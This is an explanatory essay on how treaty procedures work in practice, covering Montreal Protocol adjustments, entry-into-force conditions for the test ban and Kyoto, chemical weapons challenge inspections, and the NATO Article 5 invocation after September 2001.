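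The meeting also discussed HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas that some chemical plants produce as a by-product. Atmospheric measurements imply that annual emissions exceed what countries report by roughly 10,000 to 13,000 tonnes. Tighter limits will not help much while nobody can fully identify the sources of the gas. The parties encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for further analysis, but they could not agree on a plan for more monitoring stations.

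*10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, 2026), by four campaigners at NRDC, calls for a stronger and better-funded HFC phasedown. The parties could now adopt the stronger limits by adjustment, which would bind every country that has ratified the Kigali Amendment. If the 2027 meeting also takes place in early November, a proposal would have to circulate by early May. The adjustment could then take legal effect by about May 2028, before most countries' next cuts.

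### How much the procedure achieved

At Copenhagen, as in London, the parties adopted both an adjustment and an amendment, which allows something close to a controlled comparison. The *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* records the two kinds of decision separately. The adjustment's new CFC limit applied from January 1994, while the amendment entered into force only in June 1994, and only for states that had ratified it by then. If the parties had put the CFC limit in the amendment, it would not have bound any state on its January start date.

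The advantage shrinks over time. All but one of the Protocol's parties have now ratified each of the four amendments before Kigali, so those limits eventually became nearly universal too. The adjustment procedure mainly saved time, and it avoided years in which different countries had different obligations.

The adjustment procedure did not make the parties willing to act. Methyl bromide is the clearest example. The parties used the same procedure as for CFCs, but farmers had no comparable substitute for many crops. The parties brought the deadline forward by five years, yet the United States alone received permission for almost 9,000 tonnes in the first year of the ban. An adjustment also cannot cover a chemical that the treaty does not list, such as nitrous oxide. Lesotho asked in July 2026 for a new assessment of nitrous oxide, which it called the last uncontrolled ozone-depleting substance,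 but withdrew the request during the meeting.

The parties have never used the majority vote. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes a dispute over seats on the committee that examines non-compliance. Megumi Seki, the head of the secretariat, hoped to avoid a vote because it would be the first in the Protocol's history, and the parties settled the dispute by consensus. All the governments present have therefore at least acquiesced in every adjustment since 1990. The possibility of losing a vote may have made some of them more willing to compromise, but no large producer has ever had to obey a limit that it voted against.

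## Conditions that keep a whole treaty out of force

An entry-into-force condition is a trigger for the whole treaty. The Montreal Protocol could not enter into force until it was ratified by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the listed chemicals. Because it is now in force, its parties can tighten its limits within months.

The triggering event is the consent of governments, which is easy to detect. Each government sends a formal document to the treaty's depositary, often the UN Secretary-General, who counts the documents received. The depositary has almost no discretion, so governments rarely dispute whether a treaty has entered into force. The danger is that a treaty will never enter into force, because it stays dormant if the states whose consent is still needed do nothing.

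### Four kinds of condition

A condition can require a set number of states, named states, states with a given share of the regulated activity, or a combination of these.

| Treaty | Condition | Adopted | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High seas treaty | 60 states | June 2023 | January 2026 | 2 years 7 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not yet | 30 years so far |
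| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, including industrial countries with 55% of that group's 1990 emissions | December 1997 | February 2005 | 7 years 2 months |
| Paris Agreement | 55 parties with 55% of world emissions | December 2015 | November 2016 | 11 months |
| Hong Kong ship-recycling convention | 15 states, with minimum shares of shipping and of recycling | May 2009 | June 2025 | 16 years 1 month |

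The easiest condition to meet is a minimum number of ratifications, because no particular state has to be among them. The high seas treaty, which protects marine life in waters that belong to no country, needed sixty. It received the sixtieth in September 2025 and took effect 120 days later, even though the United States had signed but not ratified it.

A treaty that takes effect after a set number of ratifications can enter into force without the states that matter most. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea needed 60 ratifications, and most came from developing countries because the main industrial states objected to its rules on seabed mining. In July 1994, less than four months before the convention took effect, governments adopted a second agreement that rewrote those rules.

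The Hong Kong convention sets safety and environmental standards for breaking up old ships. Its drafters needed both the countries where owners register ships and the few countries whose yards dismantle them. At least 15 states with a combined 40 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage had to join. Their yards' combined recycling volume also had to equal at least 3 per cent of their combined fleets, counting each state's peak year in the previous decade. A state that joined with 100 million tons of ships therefore raised the recycling requirement by 3 million tons, so shipping states could not bring the treaty into force by themselves.

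Bangladesh, which has some of the largest yards, and Liberia, which has one of the largest registries, joined on the same day in June 2023 and together met the remaining conditions. The treaty then gave industry 24 months to prepare, so two of the sixteen years before it took effect were planned.

### The 44 states of the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. The CTBTO, the body in Vienna that is preparing for the treaty, reports in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that 71 states signed it on the first day, 24 September 1996. It will enter into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it.

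The list consists of states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. Having a reactor was a rough proxy for the ability to build a bomb, so the list includes Colombia, Peru and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as well as the United States and China.

Britain, Russia and China insisted that the treaty take effect only if every nuclear-capable state joined, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group that followed the talks. Other governments went along because they believed they could not get a treaty otherwise, writes Patricia Lewis in the foreword to *Unfinished Business*, Johnson's (2009) history of the negotiations. India refused to be one of the named states and blocked agreement at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where decisions need consensus.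 The treaty's supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority was enough, and the treaty opened for signature with India still one of the 44 states it named.

Nine of the 44 ratifications are still missing, and The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) sorts the nine states into three groups. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington.

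Nine of the required ratifications were also missing at the end of 2008, when 148 states had ratified. Indonesia's ratification in 2012 cut the number missing to eight, but Russia later withdrew its ratification, which brought it back to nine. By mid-2026, 179 states had ratified, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation*. This net gain of 31 ratifications in almost 18 years brought the treaty no closer to entering into force. Some of the missing states have also tied their decision to that of the United States, so each can point to another's inaction to justify its own.

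### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The treaty requires its verification system to be working on the day the treaty enters into force, so states had to start building the system long before. In November 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission to build it. At the end of 2025 the commission's secretariat had 325 staff, and 293 of the planned 321 monitoring stations were certified and operating. The stations detect shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. States whose ratification is still missing also take part. China hosts several stations, including one for very low-frequency sound that was certified in 2025.

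Twenty of the network's stations detected a small North Korean nuclear test in 2006, when only 60 per cent of the system was complete. But the equipment wears out whether or not the treaty is in force. CTBTO warns that it cannot keep running some ageing equipment beyond its useful life, and the signatories are still considering how to sustain the network.

The network's limits mattered in 2026, when the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. The stations had recorded two tiny seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. CTBTO (2026) replied that the network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. These events were far smaller, so nobody could determine their cause from the data alone. On-site inspections and the treaty's other tools for settling such a dispute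 are unavailable until it enters into force. China denies the accusation, and President Donald Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis" (Daryl Kimball, *The CTBT at 30*, Arms Control Association, 2026).

### How Russia came to decide Kyoto's fate

The Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for industrial countries. To enter into force, it first needed ratification by 55 countries, industrial or not. This was easy, and Iceland became the 55th in May 2002. The ratifying countries also had to include industrial countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of all industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Governments fixed the emissions figures when they adopted the Protocol, so nobody could argue about them later.

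| Country or group | Share of industrial countries' 1990 emissions |
|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% |
| European Union (15 members) | 24.2% |
| Russia | 17.4% |
| Japan | 8.5% |
| Canada | 3.3% |
| Poland | 3.0% |
| Australia | 2.1% |
| Others | 5.4% |

At first no country had a veto, because even without the United States the others had 63.9 per cent between them. But when President George W. Bush rejected the Protocol in March 2001, they were left only 8.9 percentage points above the 55 per cent required. Russia's share was almost twice that margin, and without it they could reach at most 46.5 per cent. Australia's refusal in 2002 reduced the margin to 6.8 points, which made Japan indispensable as well. Japan and the European Union both ratified within weeks of Iceland. By 2004 the ratifying countries had 44.2 per cent, and only Russia or the United States could lift them past 55.

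Russia could bargain as soon as the United States left the Kyoto Protocol. In November 2001, governments raised the credit Russia could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests from 17.63 million to 33 million tonnes a year. In May 2004, the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification. Russia ratified the Protocol that November, and it took effect 90 days later.

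The 55 per cent threshold allowed the Protocol to enter into force without the United States, the largest emitter in the group. At 65 per cent, the American refusal would have blocked it. A share condition guarantees that a treaty will cover a large part of an activity, but does not specify which countries must take part.

The Paris Agreement used the same two numbers but counted the whole world's emissions. China had about 20 per cent and the United States about 18, so the other countries could have reached 55 per cent without them. Both joined at the same time in September 2016. The European Union ratified a month later, taking the total past 55 per cent, and the agreement took effect on 4 November.

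The arithmetic only partly explains this speed. Each government chose its own emissions target, so joining was less burdensome than under Kyoto. President Barack Obama could join without a Senate vote, and supporters wanted the agreement in force before the American election on 8 November. The United States has since left twice, most recently in January 2026. The agreement stayed in force both times because the 55 per cent condition applies only to its entry into force.

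### What states owe while they wait

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges states not to defeat a pending treaty's object and purpose, which is a much narrower duty than obeying the treaty. As an example of what it forbids, one of the drafters described a state that promises to hand over territory and then disposes of the public property there before ratifying. Rydberg (2024) notes in *Deciphering Interim Obligations Under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention* that no court or tribunal has ever found a breach of Article 18.

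For many treaties, it is hard to say what would breach the duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A signatory of the Kyoto Protocol could hardly have defeated its purpose by building one coal-fired power station. The test ban is clearer because it prohibits a single kind of act. In September 2016 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly stated that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2018). Russia revoked its ratification but not its signature, so it still has this duty.

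The American position is less certain. After the Senate rejected the test ban in 1999, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wrote to several signatories that the United States did not intend to ratify but would keep to its obligations as a signatory. Rydberg doubts that this ended the duty, since the letter did not go to every signatory or to the depositary. To free itself from the treaties on the International Criminal Court and the arms trade, the United States wrote formally to the UN Secretary-General. It could do the same with the test ban, and the duty would end the day the letter arrived.

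Article 18 also has an odd gap, because undue delay in a treaty's entry into force ends the duty only for states that have ratified. On a literal reading, a state that ratified the test ban in 1998 could argue, after almost three decades, that it is no longer bound by that duty, while a state that only signed could not.

The only countries known to have tested since the treaty opened for signature are India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three named states that never signed. This is consistent with the duty having restrained signatories, but they had other reasons to stop testing. The United States, for example, carried out its last test in 1992, four years before the treaty opened for signature.

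States that want a firmer commitment can apply a treaty provisionally, which means carrying out some or all of it before it enters into force. They can do so if the treaty allows it or the negotiating states agree in some other way. Unlike the duty in Article 18, the provisions they apply are fully binding. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, on energy investment, in 1994 and applied it provisionally until October 2009, but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion under that treaty to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

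The 1994 agreement on seabed mining made provisional application the default. Any state that had supported the text in the General Assembly would apply it from 16 November 1994 unless it notified the depositary otherwise. According to the United Nations, states took 1,349 formal steps to apply treaties provisionally between 1946 and 2015, and 113 of those were for this agreement in 1994.

Only about 3 per cent of treaties registered with the UN have used provisional application. Parliaments have reason to distrust it, because it lets a government accept duties before parliament has approved them. Under Swiss law, provisional application ends if the government does not send the treaty to parliament within six months. A state can also leave easily, normally by announcing that it does not intend to join the treaty.

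Governments that support the test ban could agree to apply it provisionally among themselves, though Johnson regards this as a last resort. It would also bind them while leaving the nine listed states that have not ratified unbound, which is the situation the list of 44 was meant to prevent.

### Whether to name the indispensable states

The argument for naming particular states is that a government may be willing to give up nuclear testing only if its rivals do so too. If the treaty cannot take effect without those rivals, the government can ratify early without the risk of being bound before they are, and its ratification may encourage others. Britain and France ratified the test ban on the same day in April 1998, although the United States, Russia and China had not.

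Johnson calls the entry-into-force article the "Achilles heel" of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty because it set such a demanding condition. All 44 states listed in the treaty must ratify it, so any one of them can keep it out of force, including North Korea, whose nuclear tests it would prohibit.

If the test ban had needed 60 ratifications from any states, like the high seas treaty, it would have reached that number by September 2000, according to CTBTO's list of ratifications. Britain, France and Russia would have been bound while the United States, China, India and Pakistan were not, an outcome Britain and Russia had insisted on avoiding. But neither Britain nor France has tested since, so being bound first would have made little practical difference to them.

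An earlier start would not have settled the Lop Nur dispute, however, because China would still have been outside the treaty, and inspectors have no right to enter a state that has not joined. On this point the case for naming states is sound, since a test ban cannot verify what the main nuclear powers do unless they join. But naming China did not bring it in, and the 35 named states that have ratified still have no right to inspect one another.

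Kyoto suggests that a veto does less harm when only one state holds it. Russia could bring the Protocol into force by itself, so other governments knew whom to bargain with and what they would get in return. None of the states whose ratification the test ban still needs can bring it into force alone. A government that made concessions to win Egypt's ratification would still need eight more, so it has little reason to offer much for the first.

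Drafters can also let each state waive the condition for itself, so that cautious governments can wait for their rivals without delaying the others. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, was to take effect only when every state in the region had joined and several other conditions were met. But any state could waive these conditions and be bound sooner, and by April 1969 enough had done so for the treaty to take effect among them. Brazil ratified in 1968 without waiving the conditions, and accepted the treaty's duties only in 1994.

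## Inspection and complaint rights that states rarely or never use

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Each of its 193 parties has agreed to admit inspectors to any place on its territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice, if another party asks. By July 2025 no state had ever asked for such an inspection, according to *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention. No request had become public by the end of November 2026.

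This procedure is called a challenge inspection. Only a government can start it, by making a formal request based on its suspicions, which amounts to accusing another government of breaking the treaty. In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the organisation's head reminded governments that its staff cannot start an investigation themselves.

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

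Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and its 41-state Executive Council at the same time. The request must state the country, the point of entry, the type and size of the site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. The convention's Verification Annex sets most of the later deadlines. The example in the table assumes that a request arrives at 8 a.m. on a Monday and the team lands two days later.

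| Step | Time limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Director-General acknowledges the request | 1 hour after receipt | Monday, 9 a.m. |
| Council may vote to stop the inspection | 12 hours after receipt | Monday, 8 p.m. |
| Director-General sends the accused state the request and the location | At least 12 hours before the team lands | Tuesday, 8 p.m. |
| Team lands at the point of entry | As soon as possible | Wednesday, 8 a.m. |
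| Accused state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after landing | Wednesday, 8 p.m. |
| Accused state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after landing | Thursday, 8 a.m. |
| Team reaches the perimeter | 36 hours after landing | Thursday, 8 p.m. |
| Team gets access inside the perimeter | 108 hours after landing | Sunday, 8 p.m. |
| Inspection ends, unless the accused state agrees to more time | 84 hours after access begins | Thursday, 8 a.m. |

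The perimeter is the boundary of the area under inspection. An accused state can propose a different perimeter from the one requested, but the new one must enclose all of the original area. If the two sides don't agree within 72 hours, the accused state's version becomes final. This process can keep inspectors away from the buildings for several days, but in the meantime they can watch the exits, check departing vehicles and take samples along the boundary.

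Inside the perimeter, the inspectors and the host negotiate what the inspectors may see, an arrangement called managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit inspectors to a sample of buildings that they pick. Article IX lets the host protect secrets unrelated to the convention but obliges it to make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. If the host obstructs the inspectors, they cannot force their way in. They record how far the host cooperated, and the Council then considers whether there was a breach and whether the request was an abuse.

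This timetable depends on arrangements that many states have never made. By the end of May 2025, 51 parties had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies a team could use. Another 20 had supplied no usable information on visas. The convention requires parties to do all of these things whether or not anyone has requested an inspection. The OPCW trains for challenge inspections, but its inspectors can normally serve for only seven years, and none has ever carried out a real one.

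### Who can block an inspection

The Council may stop a challenge inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope, and three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of the 41, vote to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both have seats, 31 of the other 39 must agree, so nine members can ensure that the inspection goes ahead by abstaining or staying away.

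The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is still not in force, reverses this rule. An on-site inspection would go ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's own Executive Council voted for it. An earlier draft required a simple majority of 26, but negotiators raised the number to win over China.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What the council votes on | Stopping the inspection | Approving the inspection |
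| Votes needed | 31 of 41 | 30 of 51 |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Default outcome if nobody votes | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Fewest members who can prevent an inspection | 31, by voting against it | 22, by not voting for it |

The test-ban threshold favours opponents of an inspection, while the chemical weapons threshold favours its supporters. Suppose a council of 51 splits, with 20 members in favour of an inspection, 20 against and 11 abstaining. Under the test-ban rule there is no inspection, because approval takes 30 votes. The same split would let the inspection go ahead under the chemical weapons rule, because opponents would need 39 votes to stop it. An accused state with many friends, or many neighbours who would rather not take sides, is therefore much safer under the test ban.

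Once an inspection under the test-ban treaty has begun, the default switches to letting it continue. The inspectors must report within 25 days of the inspection's approval, and they may then carry on unless a majority of the council votes to stop them.

### Complaints about biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A party that suspects a violation can request a formal consultative meeting of all the parties under Article V, or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI.

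Cuba was the first to ask for a meeting, in 1997. It accused the United States of releasing *Thrips palmi*, an insect that destroys crops, from an aircraft flying over the island in October 1996. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to signal the plane's position to a Cuban airliner. The parties met in Geneva that August, and several governments sent technical opinions. In December the British chairman reported that the parties could not reach a definitive conclusion, partly because the subject was technically complex and so much time had passed.

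Russia used both routes in 2022. It alleged that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, which both countries denied. A consultative meeting in September ended without agreement. In October Russia made the convention's first Article VI complaint and proposed that the Security Council's members form a commission to investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without the vetoes.

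Under the chemical weapons rule the same votes would have produced an investigation, because 12 of the 15 members would have had to vote against it and only three did. Some of the ten abstainers would probably have voted differently if abstaining had let the investigation go ahead. Still, a default that favours inspection lets a government force an investigation of a claim that almost nobody else supports. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly guards against this by letting its Executive Council consider whether a state that abused its right should bear some of the cost.

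### Special inspections by the IAEA

The IAEA can ask for a special inspection if the information a state provides is not enough to show that its nuclear material is in peaceful use. No one has to accuse the state, because the agency itself decides whether the information is adequate. If the state objects, the agency's board can call on it to comply.

The agency carried out a special inspection in Romania in 1992 at the new government's request. The inspection confirmed that the communist regime had separated about a tenth of a gram of plutonium in 1985 without reporting it. The new government had good reason to cooperate, since its predecessor had committed the breach.

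The agency's samples from North Korea suggested that the country had separated plutonium several times, not once as it claimed. In February 1993 the Director-General, Hans Blix, asked to inspect two sites at Yongbyon that appeared to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, calling them military sites. The board saw American satellite images of the sites and gave North Korea a month to comply, but North Korea instead announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the board found the country in breach and reported it to the Security Council. The inspectors never got into the two sites, although the refusal helped convince other governments that North Korea had something to hide.

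The agency has been reluctant to demand a special inspection again. After Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, inspectors spent years seeking access to related sites. The board found Syria in breach in 2011, though the agency had never demanded a special inspection there.

### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

Governments often accuse each other of using chemical weapons, which weakens the common explanation that states leave these rights unused because accusing another government is too politically damaging. In July 2024 the UK delegation to the OPCW (2024) said that Britain and 12 other states had again asked the Council to help clarify reports of Russian chemical attacks in Ukraine, including with the choking agent chloropicrin. Russia has made the same charge against Ukraine. Aleshin (2026), in *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении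 химоружия*, reported its claim that Ukrainian forces fired chloropicrin munitions in January and April 2026. Neither side has requested a challenge inspection.

There is more evidence that states fear retaliation. In October 2021, when 45 states put questions to Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, Russia answered and sent its own questions the same day, according to TASS's *Russia presents response on Navalny case to 45 countries' request*. Russia's mission to the OPCW then assessed the replies from Britain, Germany, France and Sweden in *Note Verbale No. 54 from the Permanent Representation of the Russian Federation* (2021). A government that asked to inspect a Russian laboratory could expect a request to inspect one of its own. But that is a weaker reason not to inspect a country like Sudan, which has fewer ways to retaliate.

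Sudan is also a test of the idea that governments stay silent to protect their intelligence. The Sudanese army denies accusations that it has used chlorine in its war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) describes documents that The Washington Post published in September 2026, which pointed to 290 chemical munitions and two sites linked to making and testing them. The newspaper got the documents from Middle Eastern security officials, so someone was willing to reveal detailed intelligence, though a leak doesn't commit a government the way a signed request does.

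The fear of an inconclusive result is harder to dismiss. Inspectors examine a place, but many recent allegations concern an act, such as a poisoning or a gas attack on a trench, and the evidence may be gone or the place unknown. Even a clean result may not settle the dispute. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for a challenge inspection instead. But OPCW inspectors had visited one of the three sites, the Barzah research centre, months earlier and seen nothing that broke the convention, and their visit did not change the allies' minds.

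Inspectors could learn a good deal in Sudan. The specialists the Post consulted thought the documents credible but said proof would require access to the sites and witnesses. A team of former OPCW officials interviewed eight witnesses in Nairobi and found credible evidence of exposure to toxic chemicals, but could not identify the substance. Sudan has a seat on the Executive Council until May 2027, but it could not vote on an inspection of itself. Chlorine has ordinary civilian uses, so inspectors would need to find munitions or filling equipment, and they would be working in a country at war. These difficulties don't fully explain why no government has sought an inspection.

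### Cheaper ways to ask

States have several milder options. Under paragraph 2 of Article IX, one party can question another directly, and the other must answer within ten days. Under paragraph 4, the questions go through the Executive Council, which must pass them on within 24 hours, and the same ten-day limit applies. If the reply is inadequate, the asking state can seek further clarification, and the Council may have the Director-General set up a group of experts to examine the evidence. A state that is still dissatisfied can request a special session.

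European governments have tried both routes in the Navalny case. Navalny fell ill in Russia on 20 August 2020, and the OPCW verified that the cause was a nerve agent of the Novichok type. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other countries, mostly Western, used the direct route (Meier and Kelle, 2021). They asked Russia four questions, which Britain called straightforward (UK delegation to the OPCW, *Statement by the Delegation of the United Kingdom*, 2021). Russia replied promptly, but the dispute continued, and by late November 55 states had joined a statement on the poisoning.

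Navalny died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden raised his death in a joint letter, which the OPCW circulated at Britain's request (OPCW's *Request for Circulation of a Document*, 2026). Britain says that his killers used epibatidine, a toxin. On 5 March 2026 the five governments sent Russia questions through the Council. Russia replied on 13 March, within the time limit, and France followed up on 4 May (OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026). In July Britain imposed sanctions on seven people and two scientific institutes (Associated Press, 2026). Two days later Russia's envoy to the OPCW rejected claims that his country would not cooperate and said that it had given every clarification on time (RIA Novosti's *Постпред при ОЗХО опроверг утверждения о неготовности России сотрудничать*, 2026).

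He may well be right about the timing. The convention also requires an answer sufficient to resolve the concern, but nobody can compel one. Clarification requests are popular because they require little and put an accusation on record, and for the same reason the accused state can answer them without revealing anything.

A state can also invite inspectors to its own territory. The OPCW has sent special missions to Britain, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and Ukraine, among others. Such a mission can often identify the chemical, and the state that was attacked doesn't need the suspect's permission. In 2013 the Council went further in Syria and let inspectors visit any site that a party linked to the chemical weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. That gave other states most of what a challenge inspection offers.

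States probably don't use challenge inspections mainly because they have these alternatives, and also because they doubt what an inspection would find. Governments are using the alternatives over Sudan too. On 23 November 2026 the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, said that some states had sought clarification from Sudan under Article IX and that the organisation had offered technical help, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). The United States has also imposed sanctions (Free Press Journal's *Sudan Chemical Weapons Row Escalates As US Sanctions Take Effect*).

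### Whether an unused right can still deter

Supporters of challenge inspections reply that the right to request one can deter violations even if no state uses it. A government considering a secret weapons plant knows that inspectors could arrive within days, and may decide not to build it. In that case, the lack of requests is a sign of success, because no one has grounds to make one.

States may leave a right to inspect unused because it deters cheating or because it has failed, so other evidence has to distinguish the two. Official papers or defectors might reveal that a government dropped a programme because it feared inspection. Accusations should also be rare if deterrence works, but the OPCW's head said in 2025 that their number was growing. The clearest test comes when a government falls and its successor opens the files. If the right had deterred cheating, the new government should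 find nothing hidden.

In the two best-known cases, however, states kept chemical weapons they had not declared. Libya joined the convention in 2004, and after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new authorities declared mustard-gas shells he had kept back. Syria joined in 2013. The OPCW spent more than 11 years trying to clarify Syria's declaration, which it consistently reported as inaccurate and incomplete (OPCW (2026)). In May 2026, with the new Syrian government's support, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Other states had suspected Syria for years, so they had grounds to ask for an inspection.

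Both countries had chemical weapons before they joined, and hiding old shells is easier than building a new factory. The right may still deter states from building large plants, which nobody can dismantle in 12 hours, but it is less likely to deter them from running a small laboratory that makes poison for an assassination.

### Inspections that accuse nobody

States have been far more willing to use inspections when a treaty gives them a fixed number each year. Under New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The inspecting side chose the base and did not have to give a reason. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in March 2020. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also set a quota, which started at 20 inspections a year for each side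 and fell to 10.

A quota removes most of the reasons states have for not inspecting. They can send a team without accusing anybody or revealing intelligence, and an uneventful visit is normal rather than embarrassing. Both sides also know that the other will use its quota, so retaliation is not a threat. The OPCW's work shows the same contrast within one treaty. Before the pandemic, its inspectors made routine visits to about 240 industrial plants a year and carried out no challenge inspections.

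But these routine visits go mainly to places that a state has declared, so they are poorly suited to finding a hidden stockpile. They also depend on continued consent. Russia refused to resume New START inspections in 2022, and inspectors had not returned when the treaty expired in February 2026.

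## When mutual defence clauses were invoked

A mutual defence clause obliges a state to help an ally that suffers an armed attack. The help can include going to war, so the duty can be much heavier than reporting an accident or admitting inspectors. Governments have still invoked these clauses readily, in one case the day after the attack. Their allies' responses have ranged from air strikes to a fact-finding mission.

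### What the texts promise

| Clause | Trigger | What the other parties owe |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Treaty, 1947 | Armed attack on an American state | Help in meeting the attack, though no state has to use force without its consent |
| NATO, Article 5, 1949 | Armed attack on an ally in Europe or North America | "Such action as it deems necessary", taken "forthwith" |
| ANZUS (Australia, New Zealand, United States), 1951 | Armed attack on a party in the Pacific area, including its home territory | Action to meet the common danger, in line with each party's constitution |
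| Collective Security Treaty, 1992 | Armed attack that threatens a member's security, stability, territory or sovereignty | Necessary help, including military help, if the member asks |
| European Union, Article 42(7), in force since 2009 | Armed aggression on a member's territory | "Aid and assistance by all the means in their power" |

None of these texts specifies how large an attack must be. NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* explains that allies judge each case on its facts. An invasion obviously counts, and the allies have said that a serious cyberattack may count too, but a purely domestic act of terrorism does not. NATO's treaty also applies mostly north of the Tropic of Cancer, so Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British territory, did not trigger Article 5.

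The vague duty in Article 5 was a compromise. In the late 1940s the European governments wanted American forces to defend them automatically, and the United States refused to promise that. The resulting text obliges every ally to assist but lets each one choose how. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, points out that an ally could vote to invoke Article 5 and then offer only words of support. Doing so during an invasion would probably be a breach, because an ally's action must be consistent with restoring security, but the treaty creates no body that could rule on it.

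The EU clause is worded more strongly than NATO's, since it does not limit the duty to what each state thinks necessary. Its next sentence weakens it by protecting the "specific character" of some members' defence policies, which lets neutral countries such as Ireland and Austria stay out of a war. The clause also leaves NATO as the foundation of defence for EU countries that are NATO members.

It is less clear who decides whether Article 5 applies. CEPA says all 32 allies must agree to an invocation, so any of them can veto it. NATO says the treaty prescribes no procedure. It says the duty to help arises when an ally has suffered an armed attack and has requested or agreed to collective action, and that allies may assess the attack individually or together. Both accounts can be true if a veto blocks only the joint declaration. One government could then stop NATO from acting as an alliance,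 but the others would still have a duty to help and could do so on their own.

### From a conditional decision to surveillance flights

On 11 September 2001, hijackers crashed airliners into the World Trade Center in New York and the Pentagon near Washington. The North Atlantic Council, where all the allies are represented, met the next evening. Nobody had yet established who was responsible, so the Council announced that if the attack turned out to have been directed from abroad, the allies would regard it as covered by Article 5 (NATO, 2001).

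The allies thus settled the legal question at once and left one question of fact for later. According to the encyclopedia article *2001 NATO Article 5 contingency*, they acted without an American request, and Germany, Belgium, Norway and the Netherlands hesitated. Reopening the legal question in October would have given hesitant governments a second chance to object.

On 2 October, Frank Taylor, the US State Department's coordinator for counter-terrorism, gave the Council a classified briefing on the investigation, including al-Qaeda's role and its links to the Taliban government of Afghanistan. NATO (2001) announced the same day that the attack had been directed from abroad and that Article 5 therefore applied. The evidence came from the state that had been attacked, and the public could not see it. Few governments doubted the conclusion, but fewer might accept a similar briefing in a more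 disputed case.

Two days later the allies agreed to eight measures, all at American request:

- sharing more intelligence on terrorism;
- helping states that faced greater threats because they supported the campaign;
- tightening security at American and other allied facilities on their territory;
- replacing allied forces that the campaign drew away from NATO's area;
- granting blanket permission for military overflights;
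- opening ports and airfields, including for refuelling;
- preparing to send ships to the eastern Mediterranean; and
- preparing to send airborne radar aircraft.

None of these committed an ally to fight. The United States and Britain began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October in a campaign that NATO did not run. Vice President Dick Cheney told NATO's secretary general, George Robertson, about the first strikes in advance by telephone, according to a statement from International Information Programs (2001), a US government information service. On 8 October the allies agreed to send five radar aircraft to patrol American skies, which would free American ones for operations elsewhere. France planned to fill the resulting gap over Bosnia with its own aircraft.

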